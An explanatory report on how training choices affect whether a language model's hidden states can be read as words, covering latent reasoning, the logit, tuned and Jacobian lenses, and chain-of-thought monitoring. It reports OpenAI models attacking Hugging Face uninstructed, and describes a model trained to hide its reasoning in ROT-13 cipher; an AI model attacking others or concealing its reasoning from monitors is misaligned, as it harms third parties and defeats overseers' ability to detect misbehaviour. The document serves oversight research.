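# Training choices that keep a language model's internal reasoning readable as words

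## What would it mean to read a model's internal states as words?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. It computes its prediction using vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers can turn some of these vectors into words. For example, when the model answers an arithmetic problem without showing its working, they might find the number 30 in a vector from partway through the calculation.

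How often a model's internal states can be read as words, and how much those words prove, depends partly on how developers train the model. Internal states are vectors, and developers can build them from the vectors that represent words, make the model choose them from a fixed list, or reward the model when a second program can reconstruct the reasoning text from them. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from small models trained on arithmetic and logic puzzles, so it does not settle how the largest commercial models behave.

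### From text to vectors and back

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The full set of possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that many experiments in this field still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A table inside the model holds one vector for each token, called its embedding. In GPT-2 Small, an embedding is a list of 768 numbers, which are set during training.

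The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 Small). In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state.

Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, write the hidden state as a sum. After three layers, leaving out some rescaling steps, it is

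h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where h₀ is the input embedding, and a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix to turn a vector into a word. This matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the last hidden state with each of these vectors, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the process again.

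### A projection worked by hand

Vocabulary projection uses the last part of this procedure. A researcher applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens instead of sampling one.

An invented model has hidden states of three numbers and a vocabulary of four words. For each word, the table gives its vector in the unembedding matrix and its score and probability for two hidden states, A = (2, 0, 1) and B = (1, 1, 1).

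| Word | Vector | Score for A | Probability for A | Score for B | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thirty | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | 98.0% | 3 | 49.7% |
| forty | (0, 2, 1) | 1 | 1.8% | 3 | 49.7% |
| plus | (0, 0, −2) | −2 | 0.1% | −2 | 0.3% |
| dog | (−1, −1, 0) | −2 | 0.1% | −2 | 0.3% |

For state A, the score of "thirty" is 2×2 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 5, and raising e to the fifth power gives about 148.4. The same calculation for all four words gives a total of about 151.4, so "thirty" has a clear reading, with 98% of the total.

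State B is harder to interpret because "thirty" and "forty" tie. The model may be holding both numbers as candidates for the next step, which researchers on latent reasoning call superposition. It may be representing something vaguer, such as "a round number". Or it may use this vector for seventy, which has no word in the vocabulary and happens to lie between "thirty" and "forty". The projection cannot separate these cases, because its output is always a ranking of the same four words. Even a vector of random numbers would produce a ranking, so a ranking alone is not evidence of anything.

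Real projections have the same form, but the list is much longer. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined a version of GPT-2 Small that works through problems in vectors instead of text. One problem was to find the total time spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The model went through seven hidden states before it answered, and 30, 40 and 70 ranked first in three of them, in that order. Formatting marks ranked first in the other four. In two of those four, the numbers to be multiplied ranked just below the marks, with 3 and 10 in one state and 5 and 8 in the other.

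Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that projection can only show ideas that fit in a single token. A number or phrase that takes several tokens appears in fragments, and a direction that isn't close to any token doesn't appear at all.

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can also try to read earlier layers as words. Every layer's hidden state has the same length as the final layer's, so a researcher can treat it as if it were the model's final output, as *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes. This technique, known as the logit lens, does not always give sensible words, since nothing forces the middle layers to arrange information in a format that the unembedding matrix can decode.

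### Written reasoning and latent reasoning

A model with twelve layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. Information moves up through the layers, and attention also carries it forward to later positions in the text, but it never moves back down. In an ordinary model, a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only through the token that the software samples and feeds back in.

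In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning as tokens before it answers, and each new token can build on everything written so far. A calculation too long for one pass through the layers therefore has to leave some trace in the text.

Latent reasoning removes the tokens between reasoning steps. The model from the puzzle example, trained with a method called Coconut, uses its last hidden state directly as the next input, without drawing a token or looking up an embedding. After a preset number of these steps, the model goes back to producing text and gives its answer. Each vector that replaces written reasoning in this way is called a latent thought. Other designs run the same layers several times before producing a token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat these looped designs as a separate family because they deepen the computation at one position instead of adding new positions that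 later steps can use.

In a chain of thought, the software would draw "thirty" or "forty" from state B of the toy model, with nearly equal chances, and the next step would start from the embedding of that one word. In latent reasoning, the next step would start from state B itself, (1, 1, 1), which keeps the tie between the two words.

Developers have two main reasons to want a model to reason in latent states instead of written words, and the first is speed. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests on school arithmetic, GPT-2 Small used 31 tokens per problem when it wrote out its reasoning. With Coconut it used about 9, counting six latent thoughts and a short answer, but its accuracy fell from 41.6% to 33.1%.

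The other reason is how much information each step can carry. One token from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most about 16 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 12,000 bits. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an online essay named after an informal term for reasoning in vectors, makes a similar comparison but cautions that there are many reasons to expect a smaller gain in practice. The essay attributes the loss to the combination of projecting the vector onto the vocabulary and drawing a token. In the toy model, at least, all of the loss comes from drawing the token, because someone could recover the exact hidden state from the unembedding matrix and all four probabilities, but not from the word "forty" alone.

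Reasoning in tokens helps the people who oversee a model, because they can read it. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reasoning in human language lets developers check for an intent to misbehave, though they accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. If those models had reasoned in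 vectors, investigators would have had numbers to interpret instead of text.

No developer of a leading model is known to have gone that far. The nearest case is OpenAI's Astra, which loops part of its layers, according to an anonymous source. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to produce much of its reasoning as text. Several experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

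The question also arises for models without loops or latent thoughts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models can do more without written steps as their perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) falls. Every developer tries to lower perplexity, so this finding suggests that ordinary progress moves some reasoning out of the text and into the hidden states. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that by December 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to move beyond monitoring chains of thought. That makes it more important to know how useful a reading of the hidden states is.

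### Decodable, faithful and stable in meaning

People may mean quite different things when they call a model's internal states readable, and they often treat evidence for one kind of readability as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that a state is **decodable**, meaning that some method can turn it into sensible words. The method may use the unembedding matrix, as in vocabulary projection, or a second model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in text and another to rebuild the state from the description.

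A more powerful reader can find more in a model's internal states, but its findings need more checking. Barez and colleagues warn that such a reader may reconstruct the original prompt from the hidden state and then generate a plausible explanation from the prompt. A reader with enough capacity can also appear to find information in noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of reader on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels shows little about the model.

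Decoded words are **faithful** if they name what the answer causally depends on. Being able to decode a word from a hidden state does not guarantee this, because the state can contain information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

A latent thought can be decodable as words without those words faithfully describing how the model reached its answer. In an invented example, a user asks a model how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 4 boxes of 6 and gives away 3. The model produces two latent thoughts, which decode as "24" and "21", and then answers 21. However, it had already worked out the answer while processing the question, and the answer step uses that earlier result. The latent thoughts contain 24 and 21 only because the training rewarded vectors that matched the reference solution. If a researcher overwrites the first with a vector that decodes as "50" and the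 second with random numbers, the model still answers 21.

In a real model, an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignores a piece of information, because, as Barez and colleagues note, it may have used a second copy stored elsewhere.

Written reasoning has this problem too. A chain of thought is decodable by definition because it consists of words, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite several studies in which the written steps did not match how the model reached its answer.

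Finally, the words may or may not be **stable in meaning**, which means that they keep their ordinary sense as training continues. Suppose the developer trains the pen-counting model further and rewards only correct final answers. Nothing in that reward ties the vector for "24" to the number 24, so the first latent thought could drift until it decodes as "dog", as long as the later layers also change to treat that vector as 24. The answers would stay correct. The projection would still return a common English word with high confidence, and overwriting the latent thought would change the answer if the answer step had come to rely on it. But an overseer who took the word literally would be wrong about what the model was computing.

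A researcher needs only one version of a model to test whether its states are decodable and whether the readings are faithful. Testing whether the words keep their meaning takes at least two versions, one from before the further training and one from after.

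## When do the logit lens and the tuned lens find words in hidden states?

The logit lens and the tuned lens are two standard ways to read words from the middle layers of a trained model. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to a hidden state. The tuned lens first adjusts the state with a small map trained separately for each layer. Both work much better on some models and layers than on others, partly because of how the models were trained.

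### The logit lens

The final scores depend on the hidden state at layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add to it:

final scores = LayerNorm(h_ℓ + later updates) × W

Here W is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step that comes just before it. The logit lens leaves out the later updates:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) × W

The logit lens is named after "logits", another word for the scores. Its output is the prediction the model would make if it stopped after layer ℓ.

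The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. In later layers, the top-ranked tokens became words of the right general kind and then better guesses, and they often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer. In one test, the input was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", some layers ranked "million" first, but the model's final prediction was a comma. After "an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive".

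The projections almost never looked like the input, and after a single layer they were already closer to the final prediction than to the token the model had just read. Given a text that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then repeated the phrase "when people say", GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again. Because the projections usually moved toward the final prediction so early, it was puzzling that the word ranked low in them at that position until the last few layers. The model must have stored the word somewhere to copy it, but the lens did not show it there. Nostalgebraist concluded that the lens reveals only part of what the hidden states contain.

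### Why the middle layers are readable at all

A network could give exactly the same answers as GPT-2 and still be unreadable with the logit lens. Nostalgebraist's example is a network in which each layer rotates the vector before doing anything else. The rotation loses no information, but the unembedding matrix can no longer translate the intermediate vectors into meaningful words.

In the toy model from the previous section, state A was (2, 0, 1), which projects to "thirty" with 98% probability. Suppose an earlier layer stores the same information with the first two numbers swapped, as (0, 2, 1), and a later layer swaps them back. The model still outputs "thirty", but the logit lens at the earlier layer gives "forty" a score of 5 and "thirty" a score of 1, so it assigns 98% probability to "forty".

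Several features of ordinary training make a layer less likely to switch the hidden state to a different format. Because of the residual connections, a layer that adds nothing leaves the vector's format unchanged, so the format tends to persist unless there is a reason to switch. Developers also usually apply weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Finally, training rewards predicting the next token, so the residual stream has to end up in a form that the unembedding matrix can use, and any layer can help by adding something close to the vector of a likely next word.

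GPT-2 also has the advantage of using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end, so the residual stream begins and ends in the same format. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) give this shared matrix as the reason the lens can be applied throughout the model.

But in several later models, the middle layers are much harder to read. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers. In their example, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when extended to run the model's last layer before projecting. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers.

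Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens, giving them too much probability whatever the text. They averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages for the model's real output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the gap between the outputs of two models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion, was 0.0068 bits. A reader can learn little about the problem at hand from a word that the lens favours everywhere, so they need to know how often the word also appears for unrelated inputs.

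### How the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. First, the logit lens leaves out the updates from later layers, and if these don't average to zero, omitting them shifts every reading in the same direction. Second, the format of the hidden states drifts from layer to layer, and a few dimensions with very large values can appear partway through the network and distort the projection.

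The tuned lens corrects for both. For each layer, researchers train a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix converts the layer's format into the one the unembedding matrix expects. Mathematicians call this combination an affine map. Training it takes four steps:

1. Run ordinary text through the model without changing its weights, and save the hidden states and the final probabilities.
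2. Apply the map to the hidden states of one layer. At the start of training the map changes nothing, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens.
3. Project the result onto the vocabulary and measure how far the probabilities are from the model's final ones.
4. Adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the difference, and repeat.

The measure in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(v) is the model's final probability for token v and q(v) is the lens's probability, it is

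KL(p, q) = Σ p(v) × log₂(p(v) / q(v))

summed over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the toy example with the swapped numbers, the model gives "thirty" 98% and the lens gives it 1.8%, with the figures reversed for "forty", and the divergence is about 5.6 bits. Training would reduce it to zero by finding the matrix that swaps the first two numbers back.

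Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks. They needed only 250 training steps, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens. It also had lower perplexity at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model tested. (A perplexity of 100 means a prediction is as uncertain as an even choice among 100 tokens.) A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. Maps trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers made by training LLaMA 13B further.

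Newer models show the same gap between the logit lens and trained heads. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) compares them on Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. At block 15, the model's own output head agreed with its final prediction 5.5% of the time, and a head trained for that layer agreed 30.2% of the time. At block 27, the figures were 33.7% and 49.4%. Much of the information is therefore present in these layers, but the logit lens can't decode it. *AdaDecode* (2025), which trains separate output heads to speed up text generation, also attributes the poor readings to the format of the hidden states, because the original head was never trained to decode middle layers.

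### When a trained lens skips ahead

Because researchers train the tuned lens to match the model's final output, it can show what later layers will compute instead of what the current layer contains.

In a hypothetical example, a model has to complete the sentence "The currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo is the". Its middle layers work out that the country is Japan, and its upper layers look up the currency. At layer 15, the hidden state contains "Japan", but the model has not yet computed "yen". Someone following the reasoning would want to see "Japan", but the tuned lens scores better by showing "yen", because that is the final prediction. If its training text contains enough similar cases, an affine map can learn to do this by sending the direction for "Japan" to the direction for "yen", and likewise for other countries. The lens would then predict the output correctly but misrepresent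 what layer 15 contains.

Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens. Katz and Belinkov chose the logit lens because they wanted to see the model's interim hypotheses rather than a closer match to its final output. The Jacobian lens, a newer method that measures how a hidden state influences later outputs, is another attempt to avoid this skipping.

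However, the tuned lens does not simply copy the model's output. Belrose and colleagues gave models worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the final answers were no better than chance, but applying the tuned lens at an early layer gave better answers.

They also tested whether the lens and the model depend on the same information. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they erased one direction at a time from the hidden states and measured how much this changed the lens's reading and the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. This is good evidence that the lens does not rely on details that are irrelevant to the model's output. But the test would not catch the mistake in the Tokyo example, because erasing the direction for "Japan" would change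 both the model's answer and the lens's reading, even though the lens showed "yen".

The risk grows as the reading method does more of the model's computation. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a training-free method that runs the hidden states of just two tokens, the first and the one before the answer, through the model's remaining layers. This may be a good way to get an answer early, but those layers compute part of it.

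Agreement with the final output is therefore a poor measure of how well a lens reveals the reasoning. In the Tokyo example, the reading that disagrees with the output is more informative.

### Where recent models contain readable words

A study of encrypted reasoning shows that such a disagreement can be useful. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "California" becomes "Pnyvsbeavn". The model still gave its final answers in English.

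They asked the model 50 questions that each required two intermediate facts. One question asked for the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. They applied the plain logit lens while the model wrote in cipher, and the upper-middle layers showed the English word that the model was about to spell out. The lens output matched that word best near layer 58 of 80 and poorly at layer 40.

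Fang and Marks then tried to recover whole chains of thought without the cipher's key. They took the lens's top-ranked token at each step, dropped repeated words and had a small language model rewrite the result as readable English. A larger model compared the rewrite with the true text. Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and keeping only the tokens with high scores improved the transcripts further.

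A tuned lens might have done worse here. This model's final layer predicts fragments of cipher text, so training a lens to match those predictions would push its readings away from English.

Fang and Marks obtained this result under favourable conditions. They made only a small, low-rank change to the model's weights (one that can alter them in just a few directions) and did not retrain the embedding or unembedding matrices. The model had learned to reason in English long before it learned the cipher, and each cipher word corresponds to one English word. Fang and Marks caution that a model that developed its own code under reinforcement learning might use internal states less closely tied to English.

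Models also produce readable Latin-script forms internally when they write in other scripts. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, asked models to convert words from one script to another without translating them. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" in layers 20 to 40, though the output contained no Latin letters. These are pieces of "kaduva", the Malayalam word written in Latin letters.

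To measure this, Gurgurov and colleagues calculated the share of steps at which a piece of the romanised word ranked first with a probability above 10%. They found such pieces in the upper layers of Llama and Aya models for all five target scripts they tested with Malayalam. This criterion makes a chance match unlikely, because the right syllable must rank first among tens of thousands of tokens.

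They also found that a few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) control which script the model writes in. Copying the outputs of five heads from a run in Devanagari into a run in Latin letters made Llama-3.1-8B write in Devanagari. This shows which part of the model determines the script, but it does not show that the romanised syllables are a necessary step.

The same study suggests that how developers split text into tokens affects how readable the lens's output is. Llama-2 has single tokens for Devanagari characters, so the lens can display them. Llama-3's tokenizer splits the characters into bytes, so the lens shows fragments that mean nothing on their own. The hidden states could be just as orderly in both models, but a reader would find Llama-2's much easier to follow.

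Trained lenses were long impractical for models of this size. For a model whose hidden states have 8,192 numbers, a full matrix for one lens has about 67 million entries. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to about one million by building each matrix from two narrow ones. It also saved memory by comparing probabilities for only part of the vocabulary. The paper's system, OmniLens, placed 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, with six at different points in each of the model's 80 layers, including the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

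Across the many lenses, the component whose reading showed a behaviour most clearly was not always the one where an intervention changed that behaviour most. Someone who used lens readings to decide which part of a model to modify could therefore choose the wrong part.

Their tests on GPT-2 Small also show that the trained map is not unique. A narrow map trained from scratch matched the final output nearly as well as a full one, but compressing the full map to the same size raised its error at the final layer by 54%. The narrow and full maps therefore gave similar predictions through different transformations, so researchers should not treat either one as the true translation of what a layer contains. The earliest layers were the hardest to match, even for the full map.

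### Does sharing the embedding matrix help?

In a model that uses separate matrices for input and output, the first layers start in a format that the unembedding matrix was never trained to decode. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that the early layers of Llama 1 7B projected to irrelevant tokens, and they attributed this to the difference between the two matrices.

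But sharing a matrix is not enough to make the middle layers readable. The logit lens gave poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M, which all share one. It is also not necessary, since the model in the cipher study has separate matrices and its upper-middle layers still showed English words. None of these studies trained two models that differed only in whether they shared a matrix, so the size of the effect is unknown.

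The amount of training may matter more. Elhoushi and colleagues measured how well the middle layer of several Llama models predicted Wikipedia text through the normal output head. The perplexity was 1,900 for Llama 2 7B and 110,000 for Llama 3 8B, which is about as bad as guessing evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They suggest the cause is that Llama 3 was trained on more text, and report that a separate experiment confirmed this. If this holds generally, training a model for longer makes its middle layers harder to read with the plain lens.

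This fits the cipher and romanisation results, in which readable words appeared well above the halfway point. However, both sets of results came from models in the Llama 3 family.

### Training every layer to predict the next token

Developers can also make the middle layers readable by rewarding them for it. In LayerSkip, Elhoushi and colleagues trained the layers to predict the next token through the same output head that the final layer uses. Ordinary training measures the error of the final layer only. Their loss adds up the errors of all the layers:

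loss = Σ w_ℓ × error(output head applied to h_ℓ, correct next token)

The weights w_ℓ sum to one and increase with depth, because prediction is easier in later layers. In a four-layer model with one of their typical settings, the weights would be 0%, 4.5%, 13.6% and 81.8%. Including every layer at every training step slowed training and made the final layer less accurate, so they included layers in rotation instead. They also skipped layers at random during training, skipping later layers more often, to make the model less dependent on the later half of its layers.

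The table shows the results of training existing models further with this method. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Middle-layer perplexity, before → after | Final-layer perplexity, before → after | MMLU at final layer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 → 8.12 | 4.32 → 4.30 | 46.0% → 43.1% |
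| Llama 2 13B | 507 → 10.5 | 3.97 → 3.98 | 55.2% → 53.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.63 → 5.38 | 66.5% → 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 → 22.1 | 8.52 → 8.38 | 31.2% → 24.8% |

The middle layers became much better at predicting text. Before this training, Llama 2 7B repeated the word "bridge" over and over when stopped at layer 20. Afterwards it wrote grammatical sentences about Egypt, though with factual mistakes. The final layers predicted text about as well as before, but their exam scores fell, by six points in Llama 3 8B and to the level of guessing in the smallest model. Elhoushi and colleagues think the Llama 3 models' scores fell more because their middle layers needed more improvement, and suggest using the method from the start of training instead.

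The table also includes Llama 3.2 1B, which shares one matrix, and Llama 3 8B, which has separate matrices. Before the extra training, the middle layers of both were close to useless as predictors. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of sharing.

Elhoushi and colleagues designed LayerSkip to speed up text generation. The model drafts several tokens with its lower layers and then checks them with the remaining layers, which made generation between 1.34 and 2.16 times as fast. The researchers measured accuracy and speed but did not test whether the middle layers had become a better guide to the model's reasoning.

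*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, comes closer to measuring readability. To save memory during training, it divides a model into two or four blocks of layers and trains each block separately, with no error signal passing between blocks. Each block has its own small helper network, which learns to predict the next token through a read-only copy of the final unembedding matrix. The paper used models of 340 million to 2 billion parameters.

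SOLO's predictions at the ends of the blocks agreed with the model's final prediction 71% to 75% of the time. In a normally trained model, the plain lens on intermediate layers agreed 16% to 51% of the time. The comparison gives SOLO an advantage, because its readings pass through a trained helper network of two extra layers, which the plain lens lacks.

Accuracy fell slightly. The model with 1.3 billion parameters and four blocks averaged 45.0% on six standard tests, compared with 45.9% with ordinary training, and its perplexity rose from 21.6 to 23.6. The helper networks increased computation by 11% to 13% with two blocks, and by about 32% for the largest model when it had four blocks.

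Yin and colleagues also tested a version of nostalgebraist's rotation example in a model with 40 million parameters. They gave each block a differently rotated copy of a trained unembedding matrix. Perplexity rose by as much as 13.3, even though each helper network could still produce the same range of predictions. In a separate test, perplexity was up to 12.0 lower when all the blocks shared one random matrix than when each had its own. A common format therefore helps the model itself, even when the matrix that defines it is random. This gives developers a reason besides oversight to keep layers in one format.

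Neither LayerSkip nor SOLO shows that these losses make the reasoning easier to follow. The losses reward a layer for predicting the next token, which is "yen" in the Tokyo example. A model trained this way might show "yen" in earlier layers, or it might show it where "Japan" would otherwise have appeared. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the loss and count how often the correct intermediate facts appear in its middle layers.

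## What does the Jacobian lens add, and what does it miss?

In the Tokyo example, an overseer would need a lens that shows "Japan" in the middle layers, even though the model is about to write "yen". The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, does this better than the logit lens or the tuned lens. In Anthropic's own models, it often showed the intermediate step without the model writing it, and when researchers replaced that step inside the model, the answer usually changed to match. But the lens can only name single tokens, it covers a small part of the hidden state, and it did badly on GPT-2.

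### How the lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ask which words a model would become more likely to write, immediately or later in the text, if a hidden state changed very slightly. For one hidden state in one text, a matrix called the Jacobian gives how much each number in the final layer's state would change for a small change in each number of the earlier state.

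The Jacobian lens uses the average of many such matrices:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The fraction is the Jacobian from layer ℓ at position t to the final layer at position t′. The average runs over a thousand passages of ordinary text, over the positions t in each passage, and over every position t′ from t onwards. To read a hidden state, a researcher multiplies it by the averaged matrix and projects the result onto the vocabulary:

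JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) × W

Researchers calculate J_ℓ from the model's own weights, instead of training it to match the output as they do with the tuned lens.

In the toy model with the swapped numbers, an early layer stores "thirty" as (0, 2, 1) and a later layer swaps the first two numbers back. Raising the first number in the early layer by 0.01 therefore raises the second number of the final state by 0.01, and raising the second raises the first by the same amount. The Jacobian is the matrix that makes this swap, so the lens recovers (2, 0, 1) and gives "thirty" a probability of 98% without any training.

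### Why the lens averages over contexts and future words

In a real model, the same small change has different effects in different texts. Suppose a middle layer represents "Japan". The table gives invented figures for how much a small push toward "Japan" would raise the scores of four words.

| Context | Japan | yen | Japanese | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the currency | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
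| Question about the language | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Question about the capital | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Story about a holiday | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The Jacobian for the currency question alone would rank "yen" first, which is the same mistake the tuned lens makes. The Jacobian averaged over contexts ranks "Japan" first, because "Japan" is the only word that the push makes more likely in every context.

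Including future words matters because models often compute information well before they need to output it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whom Anthropic asked to review the work publicly, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Models tend to retrieve facts about Jordan as soon as they have processed his name. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word at that point but likely to appear later, so a lens based only on the next word would give it little weight. Nanda also points out that, in Gurnee and colleagues' own tests, versions of the lens restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens at recovering intermediate steps.

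Nanda also explains why a small push is better for this purpose than a trained map. A trained map learns what usually follows an internal state about basketball, including what later layers compute from it. A small push is too weak to set off that processing, so its effect mostly reflects what the state already contains.

But averaging has a cost. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which the lens picks up a direction v is a product of three numbers:

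strength(v) = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect on the final layer. ρ_τ and ρ_c lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions in the text and across different contexts, respectively. If a push along a direction has a large effect in every context, but the effect in half of them is the exact opposite of the effect in the rest, ρ_c is zero and the lens doesn't detect the direction. Ostrow and colleagues give an example of a context that causes trouble, a prompt that includes "today is opposite day", which forces the model to process every concept differently.

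The Jacobian lens uses a matrix averaged over many prompts, so it favours ideas that have a lasting and uniform effect on what the model says. It can miss an idea that matters a great deal in one unusual kind of text. The averaged matrix also may not resemble the true matrix for a particular prompt, so a reading describes a general tendency that a researcher still has to check on the case at hand.

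### The J-space

The lens assigns one vector to each token in the vocabulary, which is the direction in the hidden state that makes the model more likely to say that token. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, a researcher could rebuild any hidden state by adding up enough of these vectors, and the resulting list of words would mean nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors, and only in positive amounts:

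h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c at least zero

The J-space is the set of states that a researcher can build this way, usually with k no larger than 25. A real hidden state lies partly outside it. A state might consist of three parts "spider", two parts "legs" and one part "web", plus a large remainder that no short list of words captures.

Gurnee and colleagues chose 25 by adding vectors one at a time until the next one improved the match less than a random direction would. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's 2025 models, and numbered its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In the first third of the layers, almost no vectors passed this test and the readings were mostly noise. The readings made sense between about layers 38 and 92. In the last few layers, the readings showed the next token instead.

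Even in the readable layers, the J-space explained at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states (how much they differ from one another) beyond what random directions explained. Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping, such as tracking a loop variable in code. A small share of the variance doesn't necessarily mean a small share of the reasoning, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much variance. Experiments that change the J-space are needed to determine whether it matters.

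### How its readings compare with the other lenses

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49 without writing any steps. At the last position of the prompt, 21 became the lens's top reading at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. In a separate experiment, they copied hidden states between runs and confirmed that the model used these results at the depths where the lens had shown them.

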